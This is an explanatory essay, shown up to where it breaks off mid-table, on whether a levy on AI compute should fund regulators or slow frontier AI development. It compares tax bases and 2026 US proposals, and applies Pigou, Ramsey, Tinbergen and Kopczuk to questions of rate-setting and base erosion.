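# Should a levy on AI compute raise money or slow development?

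## What a compute levy is and the two purposes it could serve

A compute levy is a compulsory charge on the computing power that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence, or on a close proxy for it, such as AI chips, data centre revenue or the electricity data centres use. People favour such a levy for two reasons that are hard to reconcile. Some want a small, steady charge to pay for inspectors, testers and auditors of AI systems. Others want a rate high enough to make companies hesitate to buy more computing power, because they believe the leading developers are moving faster than is safe.

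Taxing AI is already a political issue in the United States. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes plans from progressive politicians that range from taxes on the text that AI models process to an excise on the energy that data centres use. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for local, state and federal governments, though many, such as a tax on robotaxis, have little to do with computing power.

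### Compute, its uses and its buyers

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. The most basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one elementary calculation on numbers with decimals. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. Companies also measure compute in chip-hours or money.

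*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas data and code are easy to copy. Officials can measure and verify computing power, and a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. The paper is about regulation in general, but the same properties matter to a tax collector, who has to find what is being taxed, count it and bill whoever owes the tax.

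A developer's compute goes to research and development (R&D) or to inference, which is the use of the finished model. R&D compute covers experiments, failed runs, models that the company never releases and the final training run that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. A levy on final runs alone would therefore have reached only about $500 million of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute that year. The shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent for Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure spending rather than operations. Final runs may well account for a larger share of operations,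 because experiments leave chips idle more often.

It would also have missed inference, which took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI also estimates how much compute five of the top frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general models of their time) were using at the end of 2025. Its median estimates range from the equivalent of 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that own very large numbers of chips. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple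 its 2025 budget.

But *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) tentatively estimates that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to models for biology, robotics or images, and to recommender systems that pick posts and advertisements for social media feeds. A levy on all AI compute would therefore charge many companies that are far from the frontier.

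### What the levy could fall on

The quantity or value to which a tax applies is its tax base. A compute levy could use any of these:

- Training FLOP. A developer would pay, say, a fixed sum for every 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a training run. The EU's AI Act already uses a compute threshold, as the National Law Review notes, though to decide which models need stricter safety controls and not to tax them.
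- AI chips. A government could put a tariff on imported chips or a fee on exported ones, an option on Ramzanali's list.
- Data-centre revenue. In Australian Academy of Science's *Data centres alone won’t make Australia an AI nation*, the proposal is a levy of 2.5 per cent on the revenues of AI providers, large cloud companies and data-centre operators.
- Electricity. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' use of electricity, as Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report.
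- Tokens, the fragments of words in which language models read and write. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a 10 per cent tax: on a bill of one dollar for tokens, the AI company pays ten cents.

Each of these tax bases covers too little or too much. A token tax covers inference but, as Faivre and Cen point out, misses most of the work of developing a model. A tax on purchases of data-centre time would cover both, but a company could avoid it by building its own data centre. The tax would therefore fall on OpenAI and Anthropic and largely spare Google and Meta, which own data centres. An electricity tax covers everything on the site, including computing unrelated to AI.

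Irwin and colleagues raise a different objection to taxing FLOP. Suppose a developer improves its model so that it writes the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations. The tax on those tokens halves, although the output displaces as much human work as before. Irwin and colleagues count this as a flaw because they want the tax to follow economic value. A government that only wanted less computing would not consider it a flaw, since the developer has done what the tax encouraged. A government worried about dangerous capabilities has more reason to object, because the model can do everything it could before and the developer now pays half the tax.

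The charge can also be per-unit, which is a fixed amount for each chip, operation or kilowatt-hour, or a percentage of the price (economists call this *ad valorem*). If an hour on a chip costs $2, a per-unit charge of 20 cents equals a percentage charge of 10 per cent. If the price then falls to $1, the per-unit charge is still 20 cents, now 20 per cent of the price, while the percentage charge falls to 10 cents.

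In AI, receipts from a charge per unit of computing power and a percentage charge on spending would quickly diverge. By Epoch AI's estimates, newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the capital spending of the largest cloud companies grew by about 70 per cent. Receipts from a fixed charge per unit of new computing power would have grown 2.7-fold, while receipts from a percentage charge would have grown by closer to 70 per cent. As chips improve and the price per operation falls, a fixed charge per operation becomes a larger share of that price without any lawmaker voting for an increase. A percentage charge is also difficult to apply to compute that a company uses in its own buildings, because that compute has no price. Faivre and Cen conclude that a tax on such internal use would make sense only per unit.

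### A charge that pays for oversight

An oversight fee is a compute levy set to cover the cost of supervising AI development. Its rate is the budget for staff, test equipment and inspections divided by the tax base. Faivre and Cen advise keeping such a rate as low as its purpose allows, to minimize disruption to the market.

Budgets for AI oversight have been small so far. For fiscal year 2026, the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main office for testing advanced models. That is one five-thousandth of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. An agency funded by yearly appropriations also has to seek its money again each year, and Faivre and Cen stress that political priorities can shift. A charge on the industry would give the agency an income that grows with the industry it supervises, and the companies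 whose work creates the need for supervision would pay for it.

Bodies that supervise AI across borders would have even more reason to want a levy. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonise national rules, monitor whether states comply and eventually pilot inspections of data centres. Such an agency would have no taxpayers of its own. International organisations usually rely on dues from member states, which governments sometimes dispute or pay late, and on voluntary contributions, which governments can cut at will. This funding would be a poor fit for an inspectorate, because its largest contributors would probably include the home countries of the companies it inspects, and a government that disliked a finding could withhold its money.

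A levy that states agreed once, by treaty, would reduce this dependence but not end it, since national tax offices would still have to collect the money and hand it over. Collection might be fairly simple. Belfield expects that international oversight could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies, and notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms. The chip registry and data-centre audits he proposes for safety reasons would also supply much of the information a collector needs.

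### A charge that changes behaviour

A corrective levy is a compute levy set to change behaviour by charging for harm to others. Economists call this kind of tax Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920. It addresses an externality, which is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and that its price leaves out. In the usual example, factory smoke, the neighbours rather than the customers bear the cost of the dirt and illness, so the factory produces more than it would if it had to pay for the damage.

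Some invented numbers show how this could apply to AI. A developer expects a training run to earn it $300 million in profit. The run also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that would cost other people $1 trillion, so the expected harm to others is $1 billion. The developer gains by going ahead, but society as a whole loses $700 million on average. The developer bears some of the risk, since an accident would hurt its owners, staff and reputation, but a court could not make it pay a trillion dollars it does not have. If the run carried a $1 billion charge, the developer would drop it.

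Even this simple case has two difficulties. First, nobody knows the real numbers. Faivre and Cen include catastrophic risk among the possible externalities of AI, and they call its probability and expected harm inherently speculative. Second, a flat charge per operation rewards a developer for making a run smaller but not for making it safer, so it corrects the harm only to the extent that the harm rises with the amount of compute.

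Competition adds to the problem by pushing developers to spend faster, or less carefully, than they would if their rivals were not doing the same. Each might prefer a slower pace for all and still hurry, because a company that slows down alone can lose customers, staff and investors to the others. A developer that spends extra months on testing falls behind, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Sastry and colleagues list "changing the overall pace of AI progress" among the things governments could do through compute, though the co-authors disagree about which items on their list would be desirable.

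A developer in a hurry does not always use more compute, however. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI infers, from outside the company, that a larger run would have taken more time and that OpenAI probably chose not to wait because of strong market pressure. If this is right, a levy on the FLOP of the final training run would have charged OpenAI less for GPT-5, the model it hurried, than for GPT-4.5. A levy on all R&D compute would have done better, because OpenAI's spending on that compute was heading from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

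### Where the two purposes conflict

The rate of an oversight fee depends on what oversight costs, while the rate of a corrective levy depends on marginal harm, the harm that one more unit of compute adds. These two amounts can differ widely. A few hundred inspectors might cost very little compared with the risk they monitor, or the risk might turn out to be small and the inspectors expensive.

Success looks different as well. An oversight fee works if the money arrives on time every year, and it works best if no developer changes its plans because of it. A corrective levy works if developers buy less compute or buy it later, and the revenue is a by-product. (Faivre and Cen add a third purpose, redistribution to the people who bear AI's costs.)

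The best base for the levy also depends on its purpose. For an oversight fee, the safest base is broad and hard to avoid. A corrective levy needs a base that is close to the harmful activity and that the payer can reduce. The same base can sometimes serve both purposes. Faivre and Cen suggest frontier training compute as a possible base for funding regulators, and a levy against racing would also target it. But economists who mainly want revenue tend to prefer other bases. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, advise governments to distinguish final AI services from productive capital investment. Irwin and colleagues likewise would tax tokens only in final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment in AI infrastructure. A levy meant to slow a race would have to fall on the investment they want to protect.

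The central difficulty is that a corrective levy that works shrinks what it taxes, which is known as base erosion. Suppose developers spend $100 billion a year on compute. A 1 per cent charge, which would barely change their purchases, raises about $1 billion. At 50 per cent, the revenue depends on how developers respond. If they buy 40 per cent less, the levy raises $30 billion. If they buy 99 per cent less, it nearly stops the activity but raises only $500 million, half as much for inspectors as the 1 per cent charge.

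Growth can hide this conflict for some years. According to media reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. If a levy cut the planned amount by a fifth, there would still be $40 billion to tax, two and a half times the 2025 base. The conflict would become visible only once growth stopped, whether because of the levy or something else, and by then an oversight body might have hired its staff relying on the income.

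## What published proposals say the levy is for

Most politicians who want to tax AI want the money to go to people who lose their jobs to AI, or to communities where data centres have pushed up electricity bills. Few want to pay for inspectors or slow developers down. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that the debate moved to which tax to use before anyone had settled what lawmakers were trying to accomplish.

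The proposals can be sorted by the three purposes that Faivre and Cen distinguish: correcting harm, redistributing AI's costs and gains, and funding regulators. Faivre and Cen advise lawmakers to choose the purpose first because it shapes every later choice. For instance, a redistributive tax can fall on profits or revenue even if these do not correspond to any particular harm.

American lawmakers published most of the current plans in 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) covers the plans from Senators Ron Wyden, Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno. The table adds four other federal plans and Virginia's electricity tax.

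| Proposal | Base and rate | Aim or use of the money | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Gross receipts of data-centre operators; low single-digit rate, still to be set | Help for workers displaced by AI | Discussion draft |
| Gallego | 10% of data centres' gross revenue | No use named in Mayer Brown's summary | White paper |
| Moreno | 100% of state and local incentives for large AI data centres | Cancelling the incentives | Senate bill |
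| Warren | Data centres' energy use; larger sites pay more | Health care, education, jobs, unemployment insurance | Op-ed |
| Sanders | New shares in large AI companies, until the Treasury holds 50% | Payments to the public and public services | Senate bill |
| Casar | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue at first | Public jobs programmes | House bill, in committee |
| Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of data-centre electricity | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure | House bill |
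| Virginia | Data centres' electricity use | A contribution to energy costs | Approved by state lawmakers |

Wyden, Warren and Casar put displaced workers at or near the top of their lists. Sanders wants the public to own a share of AI's wealth. Salinas and Virginia's lawmakers are concerned with local burdens and energy costs, and Moreno is concerned with subsidies. In the published texts and summaries, none of the eight plans is meant to address the harm of racing between developers, and none reserves its revenue for supervising AI.

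### Money for workers

Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee from 2027, so his plan matters most. In August, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) described a tax on data-centre operators' gross receipts, which are everything they take in before costs. Draft legal text followed on 23 October but left the rate undecided. The rate would be higher for data centres that serve hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies.

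Wyden's staff want the levy to raise money, not to stop anyone building. They write that their proposals "will not end data center development" and point out that hyperscalers will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres this year. If they are right, the levy will bring in income without slowing development. The August paper asked for comments on how to use the money. In October, the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) presented the tax as a way to fund help for workers, alongside a separate bill that would extend unemployment insurance and support displaced workers while they retrain. Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren co-sponsor that bill, but the committee does not list them as sponsors of the tax.

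The white paper is more useful on how to collect the tax, because it offers a way to tax companies such as Google and Meta that compute in their own buildings. Wyden's staff propose using an operator's costs to calculate a minimum figure for its receipts. This figure would include the year's rent, wages and electricity, a portion of the cost of the buildings and equipment, and a profit margin. The operator would pay tax on this figure or its actual receipts, whichever was greater.

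Suppose the portion of building and equipment costs comes to $2 billion, the running costs to $1 billion and the margin to 10 per cent. The minimum receipts would be $3.3 billion, and a 3 per cent tax would raise $99 million even if the company sold no computing. The staff suggest applying this rule to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. They would also apply it to any data centre that sells over half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services, a threshold OpenAI would easily meet.

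For all but the largest operators, the tax would exempt the share of a site's assets that dates from before 2024, so it would fall mostly on new construction. That might suit someone who wanted to slow the build-out. But the tax would cover storage and ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and it would tax an hour of training a frontier model the same as an hour of running a shop's website.

Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has proposed taxing AI companies on the value of their tokens or their revenue from AI services, whichever produced the larger tax. His bill, the U.S. House's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), went to two committees in August. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, the rates would start at 2 per cent of token value and 3 per cent of revenue while unemployment was 5 per cent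 or less, and increase as unemployment rose. At the starting rates, a company with $20 billion of AI revenue would owe at least $600 million.

The money would pay for a Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in house-building, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The rate would rise with unemployment, which is meant to bring in more money when more people need work. This link is crude, because a recession unrelated to AI would also raise the rate.

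Warren, the Massachusetts senator, has published less detail. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that she wants an excise tied to energy use, with larger data centres paying more. She would let families recover some of the rise in their electricity bills. Common Dreams quotes her longer list of uses, which includes universal health care, free education and a jobs guarantee. These open-ended commitments would need continuing revenue, so a fall in data-centre use would be a problem for her plan.

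Some technology executives have proposed charges for similar reasons. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of models, to be "redistributed in some way". Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his firm would be willing to pay 10 per cent on its use of tokens.

### A tax paid in shares

Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is legally an excise, which is a tax on a particular good or activity, but in practice it would transfer ownership. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total, so a company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million.

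The bill would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about half of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The Treasury would adjust the compute threshold every year as training methods became more efficient, so that a developer could not avoid the tax by reaching the same capability with less compute. Osmonbekov describes the bill more narrowly, as a one-time tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

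The tax would also not be strictly one-time, because whenever a company later issued shares, including to staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. This would make it more expensive to raise money for chips by selling shares, which might slow a developer that depends on new investors, though the bill does not give that as a reason for the tax. Otherwise, compute matters only in deciding who pays, so a developer that halved its computing but stayed above the thresholds would still owe half its shares.

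The bill would let Congress spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care and housing. A fund worth $1 trillion would allow about $50 billion in spending a year. But no payment could require the fund to sell shares, so it is unclear where the cash would come from if the companies paid no dividends.

### Power bills, hardware and subsidies

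Andrea Salinas, another Oregon Democrat, has proposed a charge of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than one megawatt of power capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, which implies that it would apply to 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Her bill, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (U.S. House, 2026), would divide the money among existing federal trust funds.

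A tax of this size would hardly change anyone's plans. If a chip and its share of the cooling draw about one kilowatt, the tax adds one cent to the cost of running the chip for an hour, which is 0.5% of a $2 hourly rental price.

Virginia's electricity tax was part of a bargain that preserved the state's sales-tax exemption for certain data-centre equipment, as TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. The exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). If the tax raises less than the exemption costs, the state will still be subsidising the industry on balance.

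The Canadian province of Alberta has chosen a levy of 2 per cent on data-centre hardware, which companies can credit against corporate tax. A company that owes more in corporate tax than in levy pays nothing extra, so the levy gives it no reason to buy less hardware. Only companies with too little taxable profit to use the credit pay more. Alberta thereby secures a minimum payment from every data centre the levy covers.

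Two other proposals aim to change behaviour. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, asked Wyden's staff to add a tax on data centres' energy use, which could be adjusted for any owner or operator that reduced residential rates by at least one per cent. A company could therefore lower its tax by reducing the harm, an option few of these plans offer. Moreno, an Ohio Republican, would tax state and local incentives for large AI data centres at 100 per cent. If his tax worked perfectly, it would raise nothing, because states would have no reason to offer the incentives. Both are corrective levies, but the harms they target are high household bills and wasteful subsidies.

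### What Congress might pass

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November elections, after campaigns in which data centres were a prominent issue. The law firm Akin reports in *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) that voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures decided by mid-November. The pending bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and Mayer Brown expects their sponsors to reintroduce them.

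A new excise would still be hard to pass. Akin calculates that Senate Democrats would need four or five Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Faivre and Cen note that Congress could avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, which lets it pass major tax legislation by simple majority. The president could veto a bill passed this way.

Akin thinks Congress may find it easier to remove existing tax breaks, since some Republicans also want to do so. The largest target is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the first year. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, a company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $210 million that year. Without bonus depreciation, it would save the same sum over several years, so it would lose only the earlier use of the money.

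The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours low and neutral taxes, estimates that Senator Mark Warner's bill to end the tax break for AI data centres would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That is about $3 billion a year, which would be useful to a government. It would probably be minor for the companies, because it is less than 0.5 per cent of what hyperscalers will spend on data centres in 2026.

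### Slowing automation

Another reason for a levy is to slow the replacement of workers. Faivre and Cen cite Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that AI layoffs harm other businesses. A firm that replaces its staff with AI keeps the savings on wages, but the people it dismisses then spend less, and other firms lose most of those sales. Each firm may therefore automate more than firms as a group would want. A corrective tax on automation could make each firm take account of the sales it costs the others.

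Supporters of the current bills argue more simply that the tax code unfairly favours AI over workers. Warren calls existing tax breaks for technology "effectively a tax penalty for hiring human beings". An American employer pays 7.65 per cent in payroll tax on most wages and nothing comparable on AI services. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, presents his tax as a way to offset part of AI's tax advantage. At its starting rates, the tax would offset less than half of the payroll tax on an equal sum of wages, even if AI companies passed all of it on to customers.

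A levy meant to slow automation would apply to a different activity than one meant to slow a race between AI developers. Job losses come from the use of finished models, so Faivre and Cen consider a tax on businesses' purchases of AI services. Developers race earlier, during research and training, and that tax would affect the race only indirectly, by leaving them less revenue to spend on the next model. A developer with patient investors could accept lower revenue for years and keep training at the same speed.

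### The innovation objection

Critics of these plans worry that a levy would slow innovation and productivity growth or drive companies abroad. Tax Foundation researchers favour taxing the profits AI generates and leaving the tax treatment of investment unchanged. They warn that ending bonus depreciation for American data centres could push investment overseas, because neither Wyden's nor Warner's plan covers data centres built elsewhere. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that blocking data centres would send the jobs, tax base and geopolitical influence to other countries.

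Another drawback of a tax on gross receipts is that a company owes it even in a year without profit. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* estimates that total taxes could exceed 100 per cent of a data centre's profits in some parts of the country.

Patel and Gordon consider a tax specifically on AI as a source of revenue. They expect it to slow AI adoption, but say it may raise too little to make much difference to the national debt. They prefer raising taxes on capital in general, since income from capital is already taxed more lightly than income from work.

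Lincicome himself predicts that companies will build data centres in the United States without subsidies, because demand for AI and other internet services is so strong. This supports the best reply to the concern that a levy would send data centres abroad. If companies would build in the country even after losing billions of dollars in tax breaks, a small new charge is unlikely to drive them away. The reply is weaker if the rate is high. Wyden's staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, although they suggest that obstacles other than tax may keep computing in the country.

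Supporters of a corrective levy, meant to slow a race, cannot use this reply, because their levy would fail if developers were as insensitive to cost as Wyden expects. They would have to defend the slowdown itself by arguing that the harm avoided is worth more than the innovation lost. They would also have to take relocation more seriously than Wyden does, because if a developer moved its training runs abroad, the government would lose the revenue without reducing the risk to the world.

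### Proposals to slow AI development

Politicians who want to slow AI have mostly proposed bans. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a pause on new data centres until federal safeguards are in place, Daly reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Semafor describes the progressives' wider programme as ranging from a ban on superintelligence to a tax that pays for jobs. Sanders thus has one bill to pause construction and another to share the wealth, and only the second uses a tax.

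Using a ban to slow development and a tax to raise money makes some sense. A ban sets the amount of new construction directly, while a tax raises its price and leaves companies to decide how much to build. Politicians who fear a catastrophe may not want to leave that decision to companies. But a temporary ban raises no money, and developers could resume at full speed once it ended.

Proposals to use a levy to slow AI development have come mainly from writers on AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has suggested a steeply rising tax on training runs. Most of the tax would fall on the largest runs, and small models would be almost unaffected. Warren would also charge the biggest sites most, but she would measure size by a building's energy use. A developer could then pay less by spreading a training run over several smaller sites and still produce an equally capable model.

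In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen argue that a tax should fall directly on the activity that produces harm when that harm is hard to reverse and arises from production. That reasoning supports a charge early in the process if the danger is severe. If training a dangerous model were itself the harm, a charge on customers would come too late. They do not suggest a rate for catastrophic risk.

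Under Sanders's wealth fund bill, a commission of seven would vote the public's shares and appoint directors to the companies' boards, and those directors could put public safety ahead of profit. The bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete, so the government could not use those votes to get all the leading developers to slow down together, even if it held half of each. Each board could still choose caution on its own, but its company might lose ground to rivals.

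The best-known international funding plan would instead help countries that lack chips, skills and data develop and use AI. The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on voluntary financing for this capacity-building, A/79/966, sets a target of up to $3 billion for a global fund on AI. The money would therefore increase the world's use of compute.

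## What tax theory says about one levy with two aims

Economists have one rule for taxes that correct harm and another for taxes that raise money. Applied to computing power, the two rules can lead to taxes on different things at very different rates.

### Pigou's rule and Ramsey's rule

The rule for a corrective levy comes from Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*. In Kaplow's modern version, the tax equals marginal external harm. If one more hour of using a chip causes 50 cents of expected harm to other people, the levy is 50 cents an hour, regardless of how much revenue the government needs.

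This rate does not depend on how much buyers cut back. If a developer pays the extra 50 cents and runs the chip as before, the outcome is still right by Pigou's rule, because the hour is worth more to the developer than its full cost, including the harm. Someone who wanted a slower race would call the levy a failure, and might also object that a developer who pays only to stay ahead of a rival does not necessarily create value for anyone else.

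The rule for raising money began with a question that Pigou put to Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge mathematician: which taxes on goods raise a given sum at the least cost to the public? Ramsey (1927), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Taxation*, answered it. As Stiglitz, in *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation*, explains, the taxes should cut purchases of every good by the same proportion. In the simplest case, with small taxes and goods whose demand does not depend on each other's prices, the tax on each good as a share of its price is proportional to:

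1 / (elasticity of demand) + 1 / (elasticity of supply)

The elasticity of demand is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage rise in the quantity offered when the price sellers receive rises by one per cent. A government that wants to raise money should tax most heavily the goods with the lowest elasticities, because a tax reduces their sales least.

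Suppose a government can tax ordinary cloud storage and frontier training, and that data centres can supply more of either at a constant price. The elasticity of demand is 0.5 for storage, because companies cannot easily delete their records, and 2 for training, because a developer can shrink a run, postpone it or move it abroad. Ramsey's rule would make the rate on storage four times the rate on training, for example 4 per cent and 1 per cent. Suppose also that storage harms nobody and each dollar of training causes 50 cents of expected harm. Pigou's rule would set the rate at zero on storage and 50 per cent on training. Both rules would put the higher rate on training if frontier developers were the least price-sensitive buyers, but then the levy would slow them very little.

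Later theory is even less favourable to taxing compute for revenue. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government able to tax all final goods should not tax the inputs businesses use to make them. Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) applies this result to AI. Drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection all use compute, so a levy would raise their costs. The article also suggests that the right corrective policy might be a subsidy, because chip buyers may help make chips cheaper for everyone else, although it expresses scepticism about externality arguments in general.

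This is a good objection to a compute levy meant only to raise money. It is weaker against a corrective levy, because the result about inputs does not account for external harm. Even for revenue there are exceptions. Stiglitz gives the example of a government that cannot observe how much people drive, and so may do well to tax petrol, an input into driving. For the same reason, a government might tax chips if it could not put a value on the AI that a company uses in its own business.

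### One rate and two targets

Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, treated policy as a set of equations. The government chooses the results it wants and solves for the settings of its instruments, such as tax rates. To hit two independent targets, it generally needs two independent instruments. With only one, it can hit both targets only if the same setting happens to achieve both.

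Suppose developers spend $100 billion a year on compute. The government wants to reduce this to $80 billion and to raise $1 billion for inspectors. If a 25 per cent levy achieves the reduction, it raises $20 billion. A levy of about 1 per cent raises the $1 billion but leaves spending at about $99 billion. No single rate meets both targets, but the government could meet them by adding a second instrument. It could charge 25 per cent and send the extra $19 billion to the general budget, or charge 1 per cent and limit purchases by permit.

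Tinbergen's problem concerns exact targets, though. If the inspectors need at least $1 billion, the 25 per cent levy meets both aims. A small oversight budget therefore makes the conflict much milder. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation costs so little that a levy could greatly reduce compute purchases and still fund it. The $19 billion surplus would be the greater worry, because anyone who came to depend on it would have a reason to keep developers buying compute.

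Kopczuk (2003), *A note on optimal taxation in the presence of externalities*, also supports combining the two aims. If a government can tax a harmful good directly, the best tax on it is the sum of two parts. One is the Pigouvian tax. The other is the tax that would be best if the good did no harm, recalculated with the Pigouvian tax already in the price and its revenue already in the budget. If the first part were 25 cents per dollar of compute and the second were 2 cents, the levy would be 27 cents. Lawmakers could then change the revenue part and still account for the harm.

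The result has conditions that a compute levy might not meet. Kopczuk warns that it may not hold once tax avoidance, evasion and administrative costs are taken into account. The result also requires the government to tax the source of the harm, and compute is only a proxy for danger. Kopczuk cites an example by Jerry Green and Eytan Sheshinski in which two people's consumption affects others differently but the government must tax both at the same rate. The same could be true of two developers that use the same amount of compute when only one tests its models carefully. A single rate would tax the careful developer too much and the careless one too little.

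### How a levy shrinks its own base

The size of base erosion depends on the elasticity of demand. Let B<sub>0</sub> be what developers would spend on compute without a levy, *t* the rate and *e* the elasticity. Assume for now that sellers keep their own price unchanged, so that buyers pay the whole levy on top. The tax base is then

B = B<sub>0</sub>(1 + *t*)<sup>−*e*</sup>

and revenue is

R = *t*B<sub>0</sub>(1 + *t*)<sup>−*e*</sup>.

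Raising the rate brings in more on the compute that developers still buy and loses the tax on what they give up. Differentiating revenue with respect to the rate shows which effect is larger:

dR/d*t* = B<sub>0</sub>(1 + *t*)<sup>−*e*−1</sup>[1 + (1 − *e*)*t*]

Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so revenue rises with the rate as long as the bracket is positive. If *e* is 1 or less, the bracket is always positive and revenue has no peak. If *e* is greater than 1, revenue peaks where the bracket reaches zero, at *t* = 1/(*e* − 1), and higher rates raise less money. The peak rate is 200 per cent for an elasticity of 1.5, 100 per cent for 2 and 50 per cent for 3.

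The table shows the base and the revenue, in billions of dollars, when untaxed spending is $100 billion.

| Rate | Base, *e* = 0.5 | Revenue, *e* = 0.5 | Base, *e* = 1 | Revenue, *e* = 1 | Base, *e* = 2 | Revenue, *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.95 | 0.10 | 99.90 | 0.10 | 99.80 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 99.0 | 1.98 | 98.0 | 1.96 | 96.1 | 1.92 |
| 10% | 95.3 | 9.5 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 82.6 | 8.3 |
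| 100% | 70.7 | 70.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 400% | 44.7 | 178.9 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |

At 2 per cent, the elasticity hardly affects revenue, which is between $1.92 billion and $1.98 billion in all three cases. At 400 per cent, revenue ranges from $16 billion to $179 billion. Faivre and Cen expect a tax on the AI sector to provide steady revenue for oversight. That is plausible at low rates, but at high rates a finance ministry would need to know the elasticity before it could write a budget.

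Revenue is also a poor measure of how much a levy slows development. With an elasticity of 2, a 25 per cent rate raises $16 billion, the same as a 400 per cent rate, but the lower rate leaves $64 billion of compute spending and the higher rate leaves $4 billion.

The formula is less believable at extreme values. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a rate of 400 per cent, developers would pay $224 billion, including the levy, for less than half the compute they used to buy for $100 billion. Few could find that much money, so they would probably cut their use of compute by more than the table shows.

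### How growth hides the erosion

Suppose untaxed spending starts at $100 billion and grows by 50 per cent a year. The elasticity is 1 and the levy is 25 per cent. In billions of dollars:

| Year | Spending without the levy | Spending with the levy | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
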